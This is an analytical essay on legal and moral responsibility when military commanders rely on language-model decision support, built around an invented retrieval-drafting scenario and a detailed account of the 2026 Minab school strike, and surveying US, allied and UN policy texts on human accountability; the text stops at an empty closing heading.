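# Command responsibility when commanders act on language-model recommendations

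## Language models in a headquarters and the kinds of responsibility

Command responsibility is a doctrine of the law of war that makes a military superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior failed to prevent or punish them. Courts developed it after the Second World War, when people did all the advising in a headquarters. Intelligence officers read the reports, planners wrote the options and a commander chose among them.

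Some of the advice commanders receive now comes from language models, AI systems trained on text that respond to requests with text such as summaries, estimates or recommendations. The model is usually one part of an AI decision-support system, software that uses AI to inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. When such a decision wrongly kills people, the commander may have to answer for it, but so may the staff officer who passed on the machine's draft, the officials who brought the system into service, or the supplier, the company that provides the model or the software around it. The question is whether consulting a machine shifts anyone's responsibility, and if so, whose. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which blame seems warranted for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it.

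### How a commander and staff reach a decision

Commanders of large forces decide very little alone. The US Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual whose sequence the Army still uses, lists seven planning steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and the production of orders. A course of action is a broad plan for doing the job. The staff does most of the work in the middle steps, and the commander approves one of the plans.

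Before that approval, staff officers give the commander a written assessment called the staff estimate. In *Running Estimates*, a 2024 guide from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues list its usual contents as facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. They criticize staffs for giving commanders too much raw data. If the facts are two, four and three and the conclusion is their sum, nine, they write, the staff should brief the nine and be ready to show its work if asked. So even without AI, a commander often sees a conclusion and has to ask for the evidence behind it. This practice is sensible as long as an officer on the staff actually worked out the conclusion from the facts.

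Targeting has its own procedure. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the steps as Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes them:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets to munitions.
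4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate turns the plan into daily orders for aircraft.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, a longer version of the same analysis, adds that the lawyer only advises and "the decision belongs to the commander".

### Where the language model enters

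The most ordinary use of language models in a headquarters is reading documents. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, concluded that summarising and generating text are the abilities most directly useful for military work. Machine learning was already doing some of the clerical work. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, describe a NATO tool, AI FELIX, that reads incoming correspondence and recommends who should receive it. It takes an average of 27 seconds per document, compared with five to ten minutes for a person. AI FELIX produces no analysis, and its mistakes mostly cause delays.

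Drafting is a more consequential use of language models. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* describes COA-GPT, a research system that takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds.

According to the same 2025 paper, the builders supply military doctrine in the model's input instead of retraining the model. The US military has moved beyond research. Two of its regional commands have piloted Thunderforge, a language-model platform for wargaming and theatre-level planning, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

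Ranking comes closest to the decision. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* adds that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". That establishes who has the authority to decide, but not how much a commander can check in the time available.

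Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that agents on the department's general AI platform also give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of static manuals (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Some intelligence products may reach a commander without passing through an analyst. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports a forecast by Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency for satellite and map intelligence, that by June 2026 commanders would receive intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated".

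### Image recognition, platform and language model

Press reports often run together three different things, usually under the name Maven or Claude.

Project Maven began in 2017 as image recognition. Its software would detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage (DefenseScoop, 2026), without using a language model.

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, gathers many data sources onto one map and lets a user go from a detected object to a choice of weapon to a strike order without changing screens. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s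 everything app*. Stanley put its users at over 50,000 in May 2026, and NATO's own version reached full operational capability that June, according to Rozouvan (2026), *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

The language model was the last part added to Maven, and the first one used was Anthropic's Claude, after a partnership with Palantir in November 2024. According to CSIS, adding a language model appears to mean that users can question the system in ordinary language and that the model can look for patterns across a much wider range of material. Al-Monitor (2026) says that the use of ordinary language opened Maven to far more users. The platform does not depend on any one model, though. The US Marine Corps said in March 2026 that it would not use Claude within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026).

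Sources disagree about what Claude did in the 2026 war with Iran. The *Jerusalem Post*, following the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude itself suggested hundreds of targets and supplied coordinates. *Defense One*, relying on Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other modules and does not directly recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, attributes the ranked target lists to the combined system, but incorrectly calls Claude an "operating system".

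The closest thing to an insider's account comes from Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, whom CSIS cites from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Batir said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can process thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. If he is right, the dispute is partly about wording, because a model that condenses thousands of detections affects which sites get onto a list even if another module outputs the coordinates.

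The distinction matters for blame because the systems fail in different ways, and different people could have caught each fault. Image recognition can mislabel a truck. A platform can display an outdated record, which is central to the dispute over the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A language model can leave a date out of a summary.

### One request, from the question to the commander's desk

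In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and advances the plan on the same screen. CSIS notes that the demonstration showed planned capabilities, not a working deployment.

An intelligence officer asks a language model which buildings near the port the enemy's missile brigade has used in the past two weeks, and which to strike first.

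Software searches the headquarters' files before the model writes anything. The common commercial method, retrieval, cuts documents into short passages and converts each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Suppose it picks twelve, including drone detections of launch vehicles beside Warehouse 6, an intercepted phone call, and a nine-year-old database entry that lists the compound as military storage. The model never receives the thirteenth passage, an aid agency's message from three days ago that reports families sleeping in "the old cannery", the local name for Warehouse 6.

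The software then joins the question, the twelve passages and some standing instructions into a single input. From this the model generates a draft, a fragment of a word at a time. The draft puts Warehouse 6 first and describes it as active military storage with launch vehicles present. Every part of that has some support in the passages, but the age of the database entry has dropped out. (Models also sometimes produce statements that no passage supports. This draft happens to contain none.)

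The officer corrects a place name in the model's text and pastes it into the estimate. The section chief moves the conclusion to the top, as good practice recommends. The weaponeer picks a munition for a storage building, and the lawyer reviews an estimate of civilian harm that also starts from the words "military storage". The commander sees one line and a map on a slide, which may not show that a model wrote the line, and approves. Any of the five people who handled that line could have asked for the sources.

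### The rules of attack

Three rules decide whether the strike was lawful. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction requires the parties to a war to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a place such as a school or a home is civilian.

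Proportionality applies even when the target is military. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both harm and advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation, and a strike that kills nobody can still have been unlawful.

The third rule is precaution, in Article 57. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

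- do "everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military and that the law does not protect them;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule of proportionality.

The article also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and to warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. Together these are the feasible precautions. Many states read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances. Lawyers judge a commander's choices by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

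The phrase "plan or decide" covers the commander's staff as well as the commander. Switzerland once declared that it would apply these duties only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), calls the phrase one of the few clear signs in the law of war that a human is supposed to decide. Greipl also warns that a system's output can do harm even if it does not formally classify anyone as a target, because it can shape how the people who do the classifying see the situation. The words "military storage" in the invented draft have this effect.

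More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it. Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined. Customary law, the rules states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, also binds states that have not joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study classed distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets as customary rules. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as law, but disputes parts of the study and some of the Protocol's details. In a war between the United States and Iran, the duty to take precautions therefore comes from customary law.

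### The kinds of responsibility

Suppose the missile hits Warehouse 6 and kills forty people who were sheltering there. "Who is responsible?" can then mean at least five things.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Something contributed to the outcome. | The search left out the aid agency's message. |
| Moral | A person deserves blame for what they did or failed to do. | An officer noticed the age of the database entry and kept quiet to save time. |
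| Criminal | A court may punish a person for an offence. | A commander approved the strike knowing that the building held only families. |
| Disciplinary | The armed forces may punish a breach of duty or orders. | The section chief skipped a source check that standing orders required. |
| State | A state must answer for its forces' breaches of international law. | The attacking government owes compensation, even if no court convicts anyone. |

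A language model can help cause an outcome, but a court cannot try it and an army cannot demote it. Any criminal or disciplinary responsibility that shifts away from the commander must therefore fall on another person or an organisation.

Criminal responsibility includes direct responsibility and command responsibility. Direct responsibility is liability for one's own act, such as ordering or approving an unlawful attack. Command responsibility is a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes that subordinates commit. Soldiers also use "command responsibility" loosely to mean that a commander answers for everything the unit does, and people tend to mix the two senses in public debate about AI. A commander who personally approved the strike on Warehouse 6 faces a question of direct responsibility first.

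Either way, a conviction depends on the mental element, the state of mind the offence requires. A commander who acts with intent means to kill the families. One who acts with knowledge has another aim but is aware that the strike will kill them. A reckless commander sees a real risk that families are inside and strikes anyway. A negligent one does not see the risk, though a careful officer would have. The International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge unless its statute or the definition of the crime provides otherwise, but other courts have accepted recklessness for some war crimes.

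A model's draft matters here because it affects what the commander knows. In the invented case, the commander received neither the aid agency's message nor the age of the database entry. A prosecutor would struggle to prove even recklessness on those facts. Negligence is less clear, and depends on whether a reasonable commander would have asked how old the information was.

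## The Minab school strike: what happened and what is disputed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning school hours. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As in the hypothetical strike on Warehouse 6, an old record described the building as military, and an analyst's correction never reached the people choosing targets. They were using the Maven Smart System, and accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the mistake.

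The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous officials, and from journalists and researchers using satellite images, video and interviews.

### The building and its label

The school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) studied satellite images and found that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike.

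US records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, gave US Central Command a code that marked the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used that data to create the coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old agency data against recent satellite imagery, but nobody did, and in March investigators did not yet know why. The record may have been out of date because Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

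The Associated Press's July reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, cites a US official who said an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, which would be about 2019. Too few other staffs and agencies learned of this, and the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, attributes the failure to a missed note and systems that did not exchange data.

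The US military therefore held both the correct description and the wrong one, in different places. This complicates any judgement of the commander, because the reasonable commander standard depends on the information available at the time, and it is debatable whether a note that no target developer had seen was available.

### From the target list to the approval

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, cites former military leaders on how a fixed site usually becomes a target. The Guard compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It was probably on a list that the United States has built over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at the targets again. If they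 notice an anomaly, they normally send the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had requested this analysis for Minab.

That describes normal practice and is not evidence of what happened to this target. But it does expose a weakness in the practice, because reviewers made the comparison most likely to reveal the school only if they had already noticed something odd. A reviewer looking at one image of a site labelled "military" had little reason to notice anything odd.

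*Just Security* points out that a military lawyer working from the agency's label would also not have discovered that it was wrong. But US doctrine requires officers to review intelligence from all sources and confirm the target's current status, not simply accept a label from a database. *Just Security* therefore concludes that the failure probably occurred in target development, the second of six phases in the US targeting cycle, and that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander all shared the duty to verify.

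In September, Bloomberg reported on Maven's role in the strike, citing people who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of that report, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that military records still labelled the school a Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, since a site could be on a standing list for years before Maven recommended it for a particular day, but neither account confirms that sequence.

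Little is known about how the strike was approved. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call. None of these accounts names the officer who approved the strike or describes what that officer saw, so nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the commander had any sign that the label was old.

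### The missiles and the dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. According to the Associated Press, staff at the school heard the news and phoned parents to collect their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing across the country. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day. Munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with the same weapon. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

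Sources disagree on how many munitions hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, as did Bloomberg, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Just Security counts three. The Associated Press could not verify a number for the school, but found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound. Some of the difference may arise because some counts include hits on the grounds.

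The order of events matters more than their number because, if there was a real interval between impacts, officers may have had a chance to look at the result of the first one and stop the rest, as the duty to cancel or suspend an attack would require. *Just Security* reports that the principal moved the pupils into a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. The Associated Press reports that the calls went out before any missile arrived. *Just Security* leaves open whether anyone reassessed the target or whether the later missiles were already programmed.

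Shajareh Tayyebeh taught girls and boys in separate rooms, though early reports called it a girls' school. Counting the victims was difficult because the blasts left many remains unrecognisable, and Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. The lowest total is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156, reported in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article from the openly partisan outlet Crust News.

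| Who counted | Dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, by March | At least 175 | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Associated Press |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 identified by name, including 123 children; estimated total 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child | Crust News |

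Airwars spent months checking identities against open sources, so its figure is the best documented of the five. The later counts are all close to it. The figure of at least 165 in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates from March, before Airwars had finished checking.

### Did the software contribute?

In March, US officials said investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. The officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

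Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare images and search public information on a scale that analysts cannot. A simple internet search might have been enough to catch it. This is a fair point about what software could do if someone set it the task, but the school stayed on the target list even though Maven was in use that day.

Bloomberg's sources gave a different emphasis in September, attributing the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. They said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished inquiry itself lists over-reliance on AI among its findings. The title of Erfan's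 article, which states that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, goes too far because AI was one of several causes listed.

The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines do. The officials in March were mostly explaining where the false label came from, while the later sources were explaining why nobody caught it. The label did not come from Maven, because the building was no longer part of the base by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. "Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" can describe the same act if an officer accepted a recommendation without checking it. Just Security had raised this possibility before Bloomberg's report, warning that software that took over old target codes unchecked could lend them "a false aura of analytical confidence".

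The September account probably deserves more weight, since its sources took part in the review and had months of additional evidence. But they were anonymous, and officials whose colleagues failed to check a target have a reason to put some of the blame on a machine.

The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the US military the wrong target data. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

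### What is known about Claude

Bloomberg found that Maven recommended the site, but the recommendation could have come from a part of the platform other than Claude.

Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the model was used for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the model, but the Pentagon needed months to remove it from its systems.

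Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. The New York Times reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure covers all the day's targets and does not show that Claude suggested the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

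Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company has no access to information on exactly how the military used its models. He also said he thought the strike had respected the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he cannot know this without knowing how the model was used. The objection is sound, although a person may well have approved the strike. In November, Iran publicly accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

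Claude was part of the platform that reportedly recommended the school, but none of these accounts shows that anyone used Claude on this target. It may have summarised a file about the compound or processed nothing about it. An audit log from that day, if one exists, could settle the question, because it would record what the system was asked and what it answered.

### Speed and missing specialists

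The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 6 April the total had reportedly reached 13,000. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. That rate suggests how many targets needed another review in the last day or two before the strikes, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because officers can review fixed sites well before a war.

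Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" The New York Times also noted that information sometimes goes unverified in the fast-moving first days of a war. This is a weaker excuse for Minab than for most strikes, because the school was a fixed building, its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images, and the United States and Israel chose when the war would start.

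Specialists in civilian harm might have provided another check. Bloomberg reported that none of them assessed the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply reduced the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating the "no strike" lists.

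A former Pentagon official went further and called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, which is hard to establish. Bryant also said that the lists were well known to be out of date while he still worked at the Pentagon, so part of the problem is older than the cuts. The cuts removed a group of people whose job was to look for schools near targets, regardless of the label in the database.

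### The inquiry and the UN finding

The preliminary findings reached the press within two weeks, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Interviewers spoke to service members involved in the strike. The Associated Press reported that by July much of the investigation was complete and Central Command was reviewing the findings. Central Command had commissioned the investigation, although its own officers had created the coordinates.

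CNN reported that month on problems with a separate intelligence review. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the review was delayed, while according to Crust News, CNN reported that nobody had ever ordered it. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation".

Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November (see also Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). The elections have passed, and as far as is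 publicly known, the Pentagon has not released the report and nobody has faced disciplinary action. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, said in June that "mistakes are made", and later told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, came closest to an official admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

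In a September report, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack. The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and said that leaving the old entry in the database "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted by Crust News. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

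"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission was not trying any individual. Just Security, writing months earlier with less evidence, thought that an error from stale data would fall well short of an intentional attack on a civilian object, and that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge. The mission and Just Security agree that the failure to check the building's status was serious, but differ on what it reveals about anyone's state of mind. The unpublished interviews might contain evidence of that.

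### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises further reporting by Bloomberg. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also now uses more publicly available information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

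These changes address the right weakness, because a search for inconsistencies can now begin without a reviewer first noticing something odd. They suggest that the earlier version of Maven did little to check the records it drew on, but they do not prove that it caused the strike.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, the entry stays wrong until a person changes it, and anyone using the database without Maven sees only the old label. Analysts who trust Maven's recommendations too much might also take the absence of a warning as confirmation that a target is valid. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could cause another such error even with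 the new checks.

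## Assigning responsibility before the system is used

Before the Minab strike, nobody carried out the required check on the school's old target record. When a duty belongs to a whole staff, each member can assume that someone else has done it. Since 2020, governments have published many principles, directives and declarations under which humans remain responsible for military AI. These texts differ in whether they specify who is responsible, whether they are binding, and whether they cover software that only gives advice.

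### The American texts

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, the first of which is responsibility. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed that human beings remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of the department's AI systems. The department changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel", added a duty of care and dropped "outcomes". The principles apply to all the department's AI, so they cover a language model that drafts a staff estimate, but they do not specify which rank or post is responsible.

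Chris Jenks, a law professor, discusses the board's wording in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* and suspects that it would hold people responsible for more than the law of war does. That law tolerates some civilian harm and some honest mistakes, and investigators often cannot assign responsibility for an incident to anyone. Jenks imagines a pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft that each mistake a school for a command post, and asks why people should tolerate the aircraft's error less than the pilot's. The adopted principle omits the word "outcomes" and so is closer to existing law, because it makes personnel responsible for how they build and use a system but not for everything that follows.

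The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must use the weapons with care and within the law.

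All of this concerns weapon systems. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that rank targets for an operator, so it covers a targeting aid built into a launcher, but it does not clearly cover a language model on a planner's computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would need a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing terms. Even the broader definition might change little for software that only gives advice, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, where a person selects the targets, from the three-official review.

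### Changes in US policy since January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). If suppliers can no longer set narrower limits, the military depends more on its own people to stop bad uses.

In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that.

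"Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain responsible at every level of command under the memorandum's paragraph on accountability. But the obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, not wrongful attacks. Another paragraph requires AI systems to operate lawfully, but assigns that duty to the "national security enterprise", which means every agency involved.

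The privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

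Congress may write some of the older language into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, the draft also specifies requirements such as human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe for manual control. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. The bill was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such limits.

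Few people are carrying out the 2020 principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its implementation plan were unfinished. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports these figures and adds that the division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers the same audit and reports that officials admitted projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

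### Allied and international texts

NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, require "clear human responsibility" for AI applications but leave each member to decide who is responsible.

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, goes further than most of the other texts by giving specific people a defined job. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers account for their work in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). However, they oversee organisations as large as the Army, so they are far removed from decisions made overnight in a brigade headquarters.

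*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case linked to JSP 936, deals directly with AI advice to commanders. In it, a commander launches a strike on an AI system's recommendation, but the data on civilian movements is flawed and civilians die. The suggested answer is shared accountability. The developer is responsible for the system's accuracy and the armed forces for training and guidelines, while commanders remain "ultimately accountable" for their actions. The case is meant for discussion and is not binding. It also lists freeing up several staff officer posts as a benefit of the system, though those officers might have questioned the data.

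Australia's defence AI policy, published in March 2026, requires lawfulness, proportionate controls and compliance with values-based principles. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, argues that neither the policy nor published doctrine settles what standard a commander must meet when AI wrote the recommendation. Australians may also be using an ally's software, and the article describes an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike who has to ask the lawyer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

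The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. Endorsing states also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

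A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the 2023 Hague summit. In 2024, China did not endorse the Seoul summit's *Blueprint for Action*, under which humans remain responsible and "accountability can never be transferred to machines". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed principles that again affirmed human responsibility, but the United States and China declined to sign.

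The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system. A second resolution a year later arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026.

| Text | Who is named | For what | Force | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | "DoD personnel" | Developing, deploying and using AI | Department policy | Yes |
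| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Senior officials, commanders, operators | Approving certain weapons; using weapons with care | Binding within the department | Only as part of a weapon system |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Commanders, directors, agency heads | Speech, bias, surveillance and privacy duties | Presidential order that gives nobody a right to sue | Yes, but only for those duties |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Unspecified "senior officials" | Overseeing high-consequence uses | Not legally binding | Yes |
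| NATO principles, 2021 | Nobody | Human responsibility for AI applications | Political commitment | Yes |
| JSP 936, 2024 | A senior officer in each main organisation | Seeing that projects follow the ministry's AI principles | Binding within the ministry | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | "Humans" | The use and effects of military AI | Not legally binding | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2024 | States | Respecting international law | Not legally binding | Yes |

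Most of the texts that cover advice do not specify who is responsible. JSP 936 is the main exception, but the officers it names do not work in the headquarters that receives the advice. Directive 3000.09, which has the most precise approval requirements, mostly concerns weapons.

### Are general principles enough?

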